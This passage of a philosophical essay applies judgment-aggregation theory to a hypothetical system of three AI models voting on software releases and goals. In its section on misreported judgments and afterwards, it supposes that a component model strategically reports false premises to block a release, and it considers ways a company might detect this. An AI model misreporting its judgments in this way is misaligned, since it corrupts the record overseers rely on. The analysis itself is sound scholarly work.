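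With three models, a quota above two thirds requires unanimity. In the release profile, the three models don't all agree on any statement, so the system produces no judgments. It produces a complete set only when all three models agree on every statement, which happens in 4 of the 64 possible profiles.

Larger groups can also fail to draw obvious conclusions. Suppose that four of ten models accept both p and q, three accept only p and three accept only q. Seven models then accept p and seven accept q, which meets the quota. Only four accept r and six reject it, so the group accepts both premises but has no view on whether to release the change.

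List and Pettit mention the United Nations Security Council as a body that often avoids forming a judgment. They think a group can do this occasionally, but must be able to make up its mind on the main issues to work well as an agent. The release system can't avoid the issue for long, since a change either goes live or doesn't. If the script's default is to hold back every change on which the group has no view, having no view has the same effect as deciding against release.

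### Giving up anonymity

A system with a fixed decider copies the judgments of one model. That model is assumed to be consistent, so the system is too. If the decider is A, the system releases the change. If it is B or C, the system holds the change back, because B judges that the tests fail and C judges that they don't cover the change.

The obvious drawback is that one model holds all the power. The other models' judgments make no difference, even when they agree with each other, and every mistake the decider makes becomes the system's mistake. In 30 of the 64 possible profiles, the decider's judgments conflict with the majority on at least one statement. By comparison, the premise-based procedure overrules a majority only in the six profiles where majority voting produces inconsistent judgments.

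In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit describe milder ways to give members unequal influence, which give up both anonymity and systematicity so that members can divide the work. Suppose the company has trained C to find gaps in test coverage and B to find failing tests. It could let C decide p and B decide q, and derive r from their answers. C rejects p and B rejects q, so the system holds the change back for both reasons. If the specialists are more accurate than the other models, this may well be the best result, even though it is the consistent set with the most disagreements. But the company has to know which model is the better judge of each question. If it swapped B's and C's jobs, the same judgments would lead to release.

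### Giving up universal domain

A group can also keep majority voting and stay consistent if its members' disagreements follow a pattern that List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls unidimensional alignment. In this pattern, the members can be arranged in a single line so that, for every statement, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. If the number of members is odd, the middle member is always in the majority. The majority judgments are therefore the same as that member's judgments, and so they are consistent.

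The release profile doesn't fit this pattern. Only C rejects p, only B rejects q and only A accepts r, so each member is alone on one statement. A member who is alone on a statement has to stand at one end of the line, but there are only two ends for three members.

Discussion might change this. Suppose that the models exchange reports, and C, which already rejects the claim that the tests cover the change, concludes that they also fail. The three models still hold different views, but those views can now be ordered by how much each model accepts. A accepts everything, B accepts only that the tests cover the change, and C accepts nothing. Majority voting gives B's judgments, so the system holds the change back on the grounds that the tests fail. If C had instead concluded that the tests cover the change, A and C would have outvoted B and released it.

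In *Collectivizing Public Reason*, Moen compares several solutions to inconsistent group judgments and defends a deliberative procedure. He argues that it gives members an incentive to share information and leads to the outcomes they find most acceptable. Slavkovik, however, writes that people often talk until they reach a consensus, and not necessarily by fair or democratic means. If one model changes its judgments to match the most confident report, the models' judgments become easier to aggregate, but the company loses the independent check it wanted from using three models.

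Deliberation may also fail. List and Pettit warn that even an ideal panel of experts, judging purely factual matters with no conflicts of interest, may continue to disagree in ways that don't line up. A group that relies on discussion therefore needs a fallback procedure.

### Responsiveness or reliable consistency

In the release profile, the majorities favour p, q and not-r, so any complete and consistent set of judgments must overrule at least one majority. The premise-based procedure overrules the majority on r. Copying B overrules the majority on q, copying C overrules the majority on p, and using B and C as specialists overrules the majorities on both p and q. The conclusion-based procedure and the high quota overrule no majority, but they leave questions unanswered.

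This is another case of Pettit's discursive dilemma, in which no rule can follow the majority on every question and also guarantee consistency. A better voting formula can change how often the group overrules its members and which members it overrules, but the group will still need to overrule some of them.

A group cannot rely on its members to notice and correct a contradiction by checking their own beliefs. Each model in the release profile could check its beliefs thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the contradiction appears only when someone looks at the group's judgments together.

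### Pettit's feedback procedure

For this reason, Pettit thinks that a group agent has to monitor itself. Members, or some part of the organisation, need to keep track of what the group has already judged and respond when a new judgment doesn't fit. The release system could follow such a procedure over several days:

1. *Vote.* On Monday the models accept p by two votes to one, and on Tuesday they accept q by the same margin. On Wednesday they vote on r, and two of them reject it. This vote is provisional.
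2. *Check against earlier commitments.* A program compares the result with the log and the company's rule. It finds that p, q and not-r can't all stand.
3. *Report the conflict.* The program sends all three judgments back to the models and asks which one to give up.
4. *Revise a judgment.* The models discuss the question and decide. The group can reverse its new vote on r or withdraw one of its earlier judgments, and the log then records a consistent set.

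Sequential priority would always keep Monday's and Tuesday's judgments and release the change. The feedback procedure differs in its last step, which also lets the group reason backwards. If the models' judgments are still firmly against releasing the change, the group can treat this as evidence against p or q and look at the tests again.

Pettit bases his argument for self-monitoring on the record of decisions that any group with a purpose builds up. If the group lets contradictions in that record stand, it has no coherent view to act on, and outsiders can't rely on what it tells them. He concludes that such groups must "collectivize reason", which means requiring the group's judgments as a whole to be consistent, and not only each member's. It wouldn't be enough for the group to drop an earlier judgment whenever there was a conflict, because nobody could then expect its judgments to guide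 what it did next, and it would hardly count as committed to anything.

The same holds for a composite AI system that works on a long task. Suppose the release system decides in March that a library is unsafe, and in May most of its models approve a change that depends on that library. If nothing compares the two judgments, the system may remove the library in one place and install it in another. Checking each model for consistency wouldn't reveal the problem, especially if the company had replaced one of the models in April.

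However, the feedback procedure doesn't determine which judgment to revise. In the release profile, A's judgments favor reversing the vote on r, B's favor withdrawing q and C's favor withdrawing p. If each model votes for the revision that matches its own judgments, the result is another three-way tie. To break it, the models need a further reason to prefer one revision, such as new evidence or the disruption from reversing an old judgment. For example, C might show the others which part of the change the tests miss. But the models could also agree to keep p and q because other decisions already depend on them, and so release the change even though B's and C's own judgments are still against releasing it.

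The procedure is therefore more flexible than a fixed formula, but less predictable. It takes longer, and it may not reach a decision if the models keep disagreeing. The way conflicts are reported can also influence the decision. If the program in step 3 mentioned only the votes on q and r, the models might never reconsider p.

### Do real committees follow the conditions?

It is fair to ask whether any of this applies to real groups, which seldom submit complete sets of judgments to a formula. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, put this objection to List and Pettit with evidence from the International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules more than a hundred countries have adopted. They drew on interviews with 21 people, including staff and members of the board and its predecessor, and found violations of all four conditions:

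- **Universal domain:** two people hand-picked the first board of 14, and chose mostly like-minded members. The board nevertheless split over fair value accounting, which values assets and debts at current market prices. Its supporters called their opponents "dinosaurs", and the opponents called them "space cadets".
- **Collective rationality:** the board withdrew a proposed standard because its definition of a liability conflicted with the board's own conceptual framework. It left another standard in force with a very similar definition.
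- **Anonymity:** a few forceful members dominated discussions. Some also wrote text for the technical staff, who were supposed to draft the proposals separately from the board, and helped to choose new staff who shared their views.
- **Systematicity:** members gave up some of what they wanted in one standard to get another one through. In 1995 the board's predecessor had three years to produce a set of core standards or lose the chance of endorsement by the international regulator of stock exchanges. It copied much of an American standard almost word for word and approved it after little discussion of the details.

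Alexander and Morley also doubt that groups ought to satisfy the conditions. A company may want its finance director to have more say on financial questions, which conflicts with anonymity. They see no reason for an accounting board's procedure to be able to handle a member who wants to abolish financial reporting, since nobody with that view is likely to join. They accept collective rationality as a reasonable aim but think postponing a difficult decision is sometimes wise.

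List and Pettit's best reply is that they never needed real groups to satisfy all four conditions, since their theorem proves that no group can. If a real committee reaches consistent judgments, it must have violated at least one of the other conditions, so such violations are what the theorem leads one to expect. List and Pettit devote the longest part of their original paper to how groups can get around the result, and they claim that groups do so in practice. A board that defers to its experts or trades one standard for another is using some of these methods, knowingly or not.

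They also have a good answer on universal domain. The condition requires the procedure to work for every possible combination of views, whether or not that combination ever occurs. The combination that causes the problem takes only three sensible people who disagree about two ordinary questions, and a board of accountants could easily include them.

The study is stronger evidence against the idea that the theorem can reveal how a particular group works. The theorem shows that a group has to give something up, but not what. Members can use majority voting on everything and never face the dilemma if they are like-minded enough, or if they split into two solid camps, because the larger camp then wins every vote. The conflicting definitions of a liability show that a group can be inconsistent even when it has a written framework meant to keep it consistent. To know which procedure a group really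 follows, one has to study the group, as Alexander and Morley did.

This is easier with a composite whose program counts the models' judgments, because the aggregation rule is written in the code. But the code may not show all the ways the models influence one another. If the three models are copies of one model with similar instructions, they resemble the hand-picked board, and we can learn little from their agreement about how the system would handle real disagreement. If A writes the summary of the change that B and C read before they vote, A has the same kind of influence as the board members who wrote text for the staff, even though the program counts every vote equally.

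## How a system can adopt a goal that every component rejects

The premise-based procedure derives a decision from votes on the reasons for it. When it released the disputed change, it overruled two of the three models, and only model A agreed with the result. With one more premise, the procedure can overrule all three. It can also give the system a goal if a statement on the agenda is about what the system should pursue.

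### Goals as statements on the agenda

Slavkovik points out that cooperating software agents have to decide together which goal to pursue, as well as what to believe and how to divide the work. They can use judgment aggregation to choose a goal if someone writes the goal as a statement. Suppose the software company's product takes payments through an old library (a package of ready-made code). Let g be the statement "the system should aim to replace the payment library". A model can accept g, and so judge that the system should have this goal, without wanting anything itself.

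Once the system accepts g, it has g as a goal only if g guides what it does in varied circumstances. If the first replacement library fails its tests, the system should look for another or write its own, and when it reviews an unrelated change, it should reject new code that relies on the old library. If a script only files one request for a new library, and nothing else in the system ever uses the vote's result, the system has reached a verdict but has not adopted a goal. This purposive flexibility separates the table-top robot in Pettit (2023) from the sunflower.

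The goal must also persist. The system should start tomorrow's work from g without another vote, and drop g only when it has replaced the library or found a good reason to stop. In his earlier work on groups with minds of their own, Pettit requires an agent to preserve its attitudes over time and to form, drop and act on them rationally. The orchestrator in the release system therefore has to store g and consult it whenever it plans new work.

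### Three premises and no votes for the goal

Suppose that the company tells the system to adopt g if and only if three premises are true: a, the old library is a serious security risk; b, a replacement would work with the rest of the product; and c, the company can afford the disruption. All three models accept this rule, but each of them rejects a different premise:

| | a: serious risk | b: replacement works | c: affordable | g: replace the library |
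|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | no | yes | yes | no |
| Model B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Model C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Votes in favour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Premise-based result | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Every premise passes by two votes to one, so the system adopts g. In a direct vote on g, all three components would have rejected it.

The votes have the same pattern as those of Pettit's employees on giving up a pay rise, an example he uses to explain how a group can form an intention before any of its members does. After counting the votes on each premise, the chairperson can announce that the group intends to give up the pay rise. At that moment no employee intends the group to do this, or intends to play a part in it. The employees form those intentions afterwards, because the group can act only through them. The group's intention therefore causes theirs and is not made up of them.

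Similarly, after recording g, the release system's orchestrator tells A to list every place where the product uses the old library, B to test possible replacements, and C to draw up a schedule. All three models now work towards g, but only because the system has already adopted it.

Two premises are not enough to produce this result, because at least one model would belong to both majorities and so accept g. With three premises, it occurs in only 6 of the 512 possible profiles for three models. However, the system adopts g in only 64 profiles, and most of the models reject g in 42 of those.

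Requiring larger majorities on the premises makes it harder for a system to adopt a goal that every model rejects, but does not rule it out. If a goal depends on ten premises and each of ten models rejects a different one, every premise passes by nine votes to one, but no model accepts the goal.

Whether the system is making a mistake depends on how accurate the models are. All three reject g, but each does so for a reason that the other two think is mistaken. Suppose that each premise was initially as likely to be true as false, and that the models judge independently and are equally accurate on every premise. For each premise, the no vote cancels one of the yes votes, leaving the evidence of a single yes vote. If the models are 90% accurate, each premise is then 90% likely to be true, and the chance that all three are true is about 73%. At 70% accuracy, that chance falls to 34%. The system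 is more likely right than wrong to adopt g only if the models are at least about 79% accurate.

### Specialists with no view on the goal

A system can also adopt a goal that its components have no view on. Suppose the company gives each model a narrower job. A reads security reports and judges only a, B runs compatibility tests and judges only b, and C manages the schedule and judges only c. None of them sees the company's rule, the other models' answers or g itself. If all three answer yes, the program derives g and the system adopts it.

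The specialists in the previous section judged every statement on the agenda, although the system used only part of each model's answer. Here the models judge only some of the statements. List and Pettit's theorem assumes that every member takes a side on every statement, so it doesn't cover this system.

This case is milder in one way, because the system overrules none of its models. If A learned the rule and trusted B's and C's findings, it would accept g too. When each model rejects a different premise, by contrast, the models could all read one another's answers and still reject g. But a model that rejects g can object if the orchestration lets it, which is impossible for a model that has never come across g.

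When each premise is left to one specialist, the other models also can't correct its mistakes. Suppose the models are 90% accurate and exactly one of the three premises is false. A system of specialists wrongly adopts g about 8% of the time, compared with less than 3% if all three models vote on every premise.

In both versions, someone at the company wrote g and the rule that links it to the premises. The company therefore chose g in advance, provided the premises turned out to be true, even though no component holds g. This would change if a component wrote the agenda. For example, a planning model might list possible goals and the conditions for each, and it could include g without accepting it.

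### Ranking goals by majority vote

Instead of judging one goal at a time, the models could rank several goals. Suppose the system has to choose between adding features, making savings in running costs, and repairing known faults:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | features | savings | repairs |
| Model B | savings | repairs | features |
| Model C | repairs | features | savings |

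A and C prefer features to savings, A and B prefer savings to repairs, and B and C prefer repairs to features. These majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever goal the system adopts, two of its three models prefer the same alternative. If the system followed every new majority, it would drop features for repairs, repairs for savings, and savings for features, and might never finish anything. If the models rank the goals independently and every ranking is equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or about 5.6%.

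The cycle is closely related to the discursive dilemma. In their work on Arrow's theorem, Dietrich and List turn each ranking into yes-or-no judgments on statements such as "features are better than savings". The requirement that a ranking has no cycles then becomes a logical constraint on these statements. In the example, majorities judge that features are better than savings, savings are better than repairs, and repairs are better than features. Each model rejects a different one of these statements, as with the premises a, b and c, and each statement passes by two votes to one. Any two of the statements can be true together, but all three can't, so the system is left without a ranking, whereas a, b and c could all be true and implied a goal.

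The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules do not avoid the problem. His theorem concerns rules that turn any combination of members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. It imposes two conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

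The only rules that satisfy both are dictatorships.

Dietrich and List can derive this from their own theorem because rankings provide the chains of conditional entailments that it requires. For example, one can get from "features are better than savings" to its opposite in three steps:

1. If features are better than savings, and savings are better than repairs, then features are better than repairs.
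2. If features are better than repairs, and savings are better than features, then savings are better than repairs.
3. If savings are better than repairs, and repairs are better than features, then savings are better than features.

No consistent model could accept all these statements at once, but the theorem only requires each step to work by itself. Dietrich and List's derivation gives Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties, and a slightly weaker version if ties are allowed.

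A rule that meets Arrow's unanimity condition never adopts a goal when every component prefers another available one. Successive majority votes can do exactly that. Suppose the models also consider quick patches, which hide faults without repairing them, and each model ranks patches immediately below repairs. All three prefer repairs to patches. The system now holds three votes, and the winner of each goes on to the next:

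1. Savings beat repairs, with the votes of A and B.
2. Features beat savings, with the votes of A and C.
3. Patches beat features, with the votes of B and C.

The system adopts quick patches, although every model would have preferred repairs. A majority supported each step, and the first vote had already eliminated repairs.

### Adding up utilities

Cycles disappear if each model gives every goal a utility, a number for how much the model values that goal. The system multiplies each utility by a weight for that model and adds up the results for each goal. Since numbers always have an order, the totals can't form a cycle. Arrow's theorem does not apply, because the system uses more than the models' rankings of the goals. Dietrich and List note that their translation into yes-or-no judgments covers rankings but not utilities.

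Suppose the models keep their earlier rankings of features, savings and repairs, but also consider redesigning the product, and all three have equal weight:

| | Features | Savings | Repairs | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Model B | 0 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Model C | 2 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The system adopts the redesign, although no model ranks it first. The system's priorities are coherent and differ from those of every component, but anyone who knows the components' utilities and weights can calculate them. For example, raising A's score for the redesign by three points would raise the average by one.

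A weighted sum can produce a compromise that is no model's first choice, but it cannot produce a goal that every model rejects, as long as no weight is negative and at least one is positive. If every model scores repairs above quick patches, repairs also get the higher total. If every model scores a goal below doing nothing, so does the system. The premise-based procedure can adopt a goal that every model rejects, because it does not use the models' judgments of the goal itself.

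The drawback is that the models' numbers have to be comparable. In their work on numerical judgments, Dietrich and List point out that averages mean little if the scale is arbitrary. For example, the average of experts' estimates of an earthquake's severity can depend on whether they use a linear or a logarithmic scale. If A scores goals out of 100 while B and C score them out of 10, A's scores will determine almost every result, even with equal weights.

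Weighted sums also differ from Pettit's view of group agents. He describes their desires as intentions that are either on or off. This makes it natural to treat a goal as a statement that the group accepts or rejects, and the group can then treat the goal as settled in its next decision.

### Past decisions against the present majority

A group's record of decisions can commit it to something that most of its members now oppose. Pettit returns to the example of a political party that votes on taxes, defence and other spending at different times of the year, and supposes that its members have these views:

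| | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | no | yes | no |
| Member B | no | no | yes |
| Member C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

Each member has a consistent plan. A would pay for defence by cutting other spending, B would cut defence, and C would raise taxes. In March the party promises not to raise taxes, and in June it promises to spend more on defence. By September it can keep both promises only by holding down other spending, although B and C, a majority, want to increase it.

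Pettit allows the party to withdraw a promise occasionally, but thinks it would become a laughing stock if it did so often. A composite AI system can have a practical reason to keep its commitments, even if it may have no reputation to protect. For example, if the release system has replaced the payment library in half of the product, a vote to stop would leave the company with two libraries to maintain.

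Stored commitments can even sustain a goal after it has lost all support. Suppose the system adopts g in March, when each premise has two supporters. In May the company installs three new models, all of which would reject a, b and c. The log already contains answers on these premises, so the orchestrator doesn't query the new models about them and assigns tasks as before. The system is now pursuing g even though none of its components accepts g or any of the premises for it.

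The longer the system pursues g, the harder g may be to remove. Suppose the log contains five later decisions that make sense only if the system is replacing the library, such as a decision to stop testing the old one, and the new models then vote against continuing. If the system resolves conflicts by reversing as few judgments as possible, it will overturn the new vote even if no component defends g, because giving up g would also mean reversing the five decisions that depend on it.

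Pettit (2023) lists a capacity for commitment among the elements of group agency, so a system that never held on to a goal would be a poor candidate for an agent. He also says that an agent must tend to give up a belief when it comes across evidence against it, so a system that never reconsidered its log would fall short too.

### Revising judgments in the light of new information

A composite can take in new information in two ways. It can pass the information to its components, let them revise their judgments, and aggregate the results. Or it can revise the group judgments in its log without changing the components' judgments. Dietrich and List (2024), in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, call a group dynamically rational if both methods always give the same result, and show that this is hard to achieve.

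Their example involves three people and three statements about the climate, but it also works with the payment library. Suppose the system now decides on g by a direct majority vote. The models also judge e, "attackers have found a way to exploit the library", and the conditional "if attackers have found a way to exploit the library, the system should replace it". A model can reject the conditional and still accept g for a different reason. But a model that accepts both e and the conditional must accept g.

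| | e: before | Conditional: before | g: before | e: after | Conditional: after | g: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Model B | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Model C | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |

At first, the majority rejects all three statements. The models then learn that e is true. B accepts the conditional, so it now accepts g, which creates a majority for replacing the library. But if the system only revises its log, it adds e and changes nothing else, because the group never accepted the conditional. It therefore keeps the old library, although two of its three models would replace it given the same information. The log records only the majority judgments, so it omits B's reason to change its mind.

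Dietrich and List prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. On any agenda where majority voting can produce a contradiction, no rule is dynamically rational if it meets five conditions. It must satisfy universal domain and systematicity, its result must depend on the members' judgments, extra support for an accepted statement must never overturn it, and the group must not simply accept whatever a fixed set of members agree on. The theorem also assumes that when the group revises its judgments, it accepts what it learns, changes nothing if it already accepted it, and keeps complete and consistent judgments complete and consistent. The theorem doesn't require the group's own judgments to be consistent. Dietrich and List conclude that groups can rarely become rational agents just by aggregating their members' attitudes, without some group-level reasoning.

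The problem is less severe when groups use probabilities. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) studies groups that average their members' probabilities. In its example, three people all think there is a 70% chance that an ageing population is straining health care and pensions. They give chances of 80%, 50% and 40% that the country needs new immigration policies to attract skilled workers, and 60%, 50% and 30% that both statements are true. If they learn that ageing is causing the strain, the group's probability for the immigration statement becomes about 67%, whether they update or average first.

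The order makes no difference here because all three started with the same probability for the statement they learned. If they had instead learned that the country needs new immigration policies, to which they gave different probabilities, the group's probability for the statement about ageing would be 83.3% with updating first and 82.4% with averaging first. Gordienko and colleagues prove that averaging is dynamically rational if new information concerns only statements to which all members already give the same probabilities. This is a serious restriction because components are most useful to each other when they disagree.

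For yes-or-no judgments, the most practical solution is again the premise-based procedure. Dietrich and List show that it is dynamically rational if the group also revises its judgments by way of the premises. Suppose the system has adopted g because it accepts a, b and c, and then learns that the old library is not a security risk. The system no longer derives g, whether the models revise first and all reject a, or the system removes a from its log. Revising the log works only if it contains the premises as well as the goal. If it contains only g, the system keeps the goal even after learning that a is false.

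Even a complete log has a drawback, because a system that revises its judgments through the premises may fail to accept new information about the conclusion. Suppose the company tells the system that it should not replace the library, but doesn't say which premise is wrong. The system may keep a, b and c and derive g from them again.

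## Whether a group's goals reduce to those of its members

List and Pettit (2006), in *Group agency and supervenience*, hold that there is nothing mysterious about a group having a goal that every member rejects, because a group's capacity to act as an agent supervenes on what its members contribute. Supervenience is a kind of dependence. A group's attitudes cannot change unless something about the members or their organisation changes, just as the picture on a screen cannot change unless a pixel does.

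List and Pettit argue that if a group is to be rational, its judgment on a statement generally has to depend on the members' whole sets of judgments, covering many statements, and not just on their judgments on that statement. They call this "setwise" rather than "proposition-wise" supervenience.

### Identical votes, different goals

The release system's payment library illustrates the difference. In the disputed profile below, which comes from the previous section, each model rejects a different one of the three premises for g, the goal of replacing the library. In the unanimous profile, every model rejects all three. The system uses the premise-based procedure in both cases.

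| | Disputed profile: a, b, c | Disputed profile: g | Unanimous profile: a, b, c | Unanimous profile: g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | no, yes, yes | no | no, no, no | no |
| Model B | yes, no, yes | no | no, no, no | no |
| Model C | yes, yes, no | no | no, no, no | no |
| System | yes, yes, yes | **yes** | no, no, no | **no** |

In both cases all three models reject g, so someone who saw only their views on g could not tell which system was about to replace the library. The system's view on g is therefore not a function of the models' views on g. The full profiles differ between the two cases, as supervenience requires.

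Adding supporters of g does not always lead the system to accept it either. If A accepts all three premises while B and C reject them all, the system rejects g even though it has one supporter, one more than in the disputed profile.

The models' views on g still carry a lot of information:

| Models that accept g | Possible profiles | Profiles in which the system adopts g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 343 | 6 |
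| 1 | 147 | 36 |
| 2 | 21 | 21 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

If all 512 profiles were equally likely, someone who always guessed that the system shares the majority's view on g would be right in 470 of them, or about 92%.

The library example supports an objection in *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012). The paper reads List and Pettit's book as claiming that group attitudes depend on members so holistically that nobody can predict facts about the group from facts about its members. On this reading, List and Pettit infer this from the facts that groups must often believe what few members believe and that a group's belief in one statement often depends on members' attitudes to other statements. The paper calls the inference invalid. Both facts hold in the library example, yet a one-line program can compute g from the profile, and even a crude guess is usually right. The narrower claim that g is not a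 function of the models' views on g still holds.

The profile alone does not determine whether the system pursues g, because the procedure also matters. If the system took a direct vote on g, it would reject g in the disputed profile. The log can matter as well. The three new models the company installed in May had the unanimous profile, but the system kept pursuing g because of the answers in its log. The claim that group attitudes supervene on the members and their organisation is true of this system only if "organisation" includes what the system has stored.

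### List's argument that group agents are real

Even if nothing mysterious is going on, one can ask whether the system really has the goal or whether this is just a convenient way of talking. List offers an argument that some groups really are agents:

1. We cannot make sense of how certain organised collectives behave without ascribing intentional agency to them.
2. If we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has that property.
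3. We therefore have a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really have intentional agency.

The second premise comes from the general view that we should consult our best scientific theories to decide what exists. List draws a comparison with gravity and electromagnetic fields, which we take to be real because physics cannot explain certain phenomena without them. The justification is provisional because the theories may change.

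Usefulness alone would not be enough. Economists sometimes model all of a country's households as one representative household, and nobody concludes that this household exists. But they can also model households separately, so the representative household is not indispensable, and the second premise does not apply to it. The second premise is plausible because indispensability is such a demanding condition, so the argument depends mostly on whether the first premise is true.

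List supports the first premise with examples from social science, including economists' models of firms and models of the Cold War as a game between the United States and the Soviet Union. These examples show that ascribing goals to groups is useful, but they leave open whether a theory about managers, voters and generals could be just as useful.

Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, distinguishes three ways to deny that group agents are real and rejects them all. The first is that talk of a group's goals is a metaphor, the second is that the agency really belongs to some other individual or individuals, and the third is that group agents play no indispensable role in a theory of the social world. The third contradicts List's first premise.

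The release system provides a fairly clean test. Suppose it rejects a harmless-looking change, and an engineer wants to know why. One explanation is that the system aims to replace the payment library, and the change adds code that relies on it. This would be true in any of the 64 profiles that lead the system to adopt g, and would still be true after the company replaced model B. A list of the actual votes covers only one of the 64 profiles. It doesn't show that the other 63 would have led to the same rejection, and adding that information would bring the goal back into the explanation in different words.

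A sceptic can reply that g is just a line in a log, and that the engineer only needs to read that line and the code that uses it. That seems right for such a small system, and talk of goals merely saves time. Such talk becomes harder to avoid when the system has many ways to pursue g. List describes his first premise as partly empirical, so it may hold for some composites and not for others, and behavioural tests can help tell which.

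### Members who misreport their judgments

Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, gives a reason to think the individual level explains more. The theory of judgment aggregation takes members' judgments as inputs, but a procedure receives members' reports, and a member who cares about the result may report something other than their judgment.

In the release profile, only A accepts both p (the tests cover the change) and q (the tests pass), but the premise-based procedure releases the change. Suppose B's training has made it favour holding back any change it judges should not go out. B can stop the release by reporting that the tests don't cover the change, although it judges that they do. C can do the same by misreporting q.

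| Reports | Votes for p | Votes for q | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 2 | 2 | release |
| B misreports p | 1 | 2 | hold back |
| C misreports q | 2 | 1 | hold back |
| Both misreport | 1 | 1 | hold back |

If only B misreports, the log will record that the tests don't cover the change, even though A and B both judge that they do. A component that relies on the log may then write unnecessary tests.

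For realists such as List and Pettit, part of the evidence that a group makes up its own mind is that different procedures give different results for the same members. Moen's main argument is that strategic voting removes this difference, so that what the members care about determines the result whichever procedure is used. If B and C care most about the release decision, the premise-based procedure holds the change back because they misreport a premise, and a procedure that gives priority to the vote on r holds it back because they vote sincerely. If they care most about the premises, both procedures release the change. Under the premise-based procedure, the members vote sincerely. Under a procedure that gives priority to r, rejecting r would force the group to give up p or q as well, so whichever model accepts the premise at risk has a reason to vote for release. Moen finds the same pattern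 for the distance-based rule.

Moen thinks deliberation does not support realism about group agents. He regards Pettit's feedback procedure as strategic bargaining among individuals, which ordinary decision theory can explain without positing a group agent.

Strategic voting can also make a group believe something that none of its members believes. In Moen's example, a political party with three members will support policies to cut greenhouse gas emissions if it accepts that emissions cause global warming, that cutting them won't harm the economy and that cutting them won't restrict liberty too much. All three members accept the first statement. One member rejects the claim about the economy and another rejects the claim about liberty, so both oppose the policy. To be sure of blocking it, they vote against all three statements, and the party therefore denies that emissions cause global warming.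 Moen argues that the members' reasons for misreporting their beliefs explain this error, and that an observer who treats the party as a rational agent can't explain it, because the evidence was easy to get.

This last argument seems weaker than the one about procedures. People also talk themselves out of believing facts when they dislike what follows from them, and we still treat them as agents. The party looks much like a person who does this. Moen also accepts that strategic voting need not make a group inconsistent. In his examples, it removes the inconsistency before any procedure is needed to resolve it.

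The argument about procedures depends on what members want. Moen grants that if members preferred to report their judgments honestly, the group's attitudes would depend on its procedure, and the group would control them in the way realists claim. He doubts that anyone can instill this preference. List and Pettit suggest a culture in which members approve of honesty and disapprove of strategic voting. Moen replies that this works only if members know one another's real judgments, want one another's approval, and receive it for honesty. If most members like the result of a lie, they are unlikely to punish the liar.

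### Why no good rule removes the opportunity

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, show that there are limited options for designing a procedure that makes misreporting pointless. They call a rule manipulable if there is some profile in which a member can, by misreporting, change the group's judgment on a statement to match the member's own, whether or not the member would want to.

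Their theorem applies to agendas whose statements have close enough logical connections. On such agendas, a rule that accepts every profile, always gives complete and consistent judgments, and doesn't fix any result in advance is safe from manipulation only if it is a dictatorship. For one version of the release agenda, this follows from a proof given earlier:

1. *A non-manipulable rule is independent.* Suppose the group's judgment on p changed when one model kept its view on p but changed its other answers. In one of the two cases, the group would disagree with that model about p. The model could then get its way by giving the answers from the other case.
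2. *Extra support never hurts.* Suppose the group dropped p because a model had started to accept it. That model could get p accepted again by pretending to reject it.
3. *The rule preserves unanimity.* No result is fixed in advance, so the group accepts p in at least one profile. Extra support never hurts, so it also accepts p when every model does. By the same reasoning, it rejects p when every model does.

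So the rule is independent and preserves unanimity. The earlier proof showed that only dictatorships meet both conditions once the agenda includes s, "keep the change on file". Without s, the company can still give every model a veto on p, q and r. Nobody can manipulate that rule, but one mistaken model can block any release.

The premise-based procedure fails at the first step, because its result on r depends on the answers to p and q. Dietrich and List find that it gives members an incentive to misreport their judgments unless they care about the group's reasons. Voting on the conclusion is less vulnerable to misreporting. If all members care only about the conclusion and vote strategically, the two procedures give the same judgments in equilibrium, where no member can gain by changing only its own vote.

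Numerical estimates raise the same problem. Suppose three models put the chance that a change will cause a fault at 10%, 20% and 60%. The average is 30%, and the model with the lowest estimate can lower it to about 27% by reporting zero. Reporting zero leaves the median at 20%. But medians of linked quantities can contradict one another, as the estimates of a country's productivity, employment and GDP did. In their more recent work on collective intelligence, Dietrich and List prove that when three or more variables are linked in this way, no non-manipulable rule can accept every profile, always give consistent estimates, treat members equally and favour neither side when the group splits into two camps. They add that members may not manipulate a rule that allows it, depending on how much they know about the others' judgments and whether they care about being truthful.

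A company that builds a composite can influence both, though hiding the other models' answers would achieve little in this case. If B cares only about stopping the release, rejecting both premises is its safest choice whatever A and C report. Keeping B from knowing how its answers will be used would help more. A specialist that judges test coverage but has never seen the release rule has no obvious way to work out which false report would serve its goal. The company could also ask B about the same tests when no release depends on the answer, and compare the two reports. Human committees can rarely use either method.

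Moen's objection is therefore weaker against composites than against committees, provided that the composites' components report honestly, which they may not. Under the premise-based procedure, a model has an incentive to misreport its judgments on the premises if the company rewards it for the system's final decisions. A capable model may also infer the purpose of a question without being told.

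### Whether group intentions have to be rational

Moen thinks members' strategies undermine the procedure, whereas Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts the procedure and questions the group's rationality. People routinely ascribe intentions to boards, courts and parliaments, but the aggregation theorems show that the rules these bodies use cannot guarantee that their intentions will fit their beliefs. So either the rules do not determine all of these intentions, or some of the intentions are not rational.

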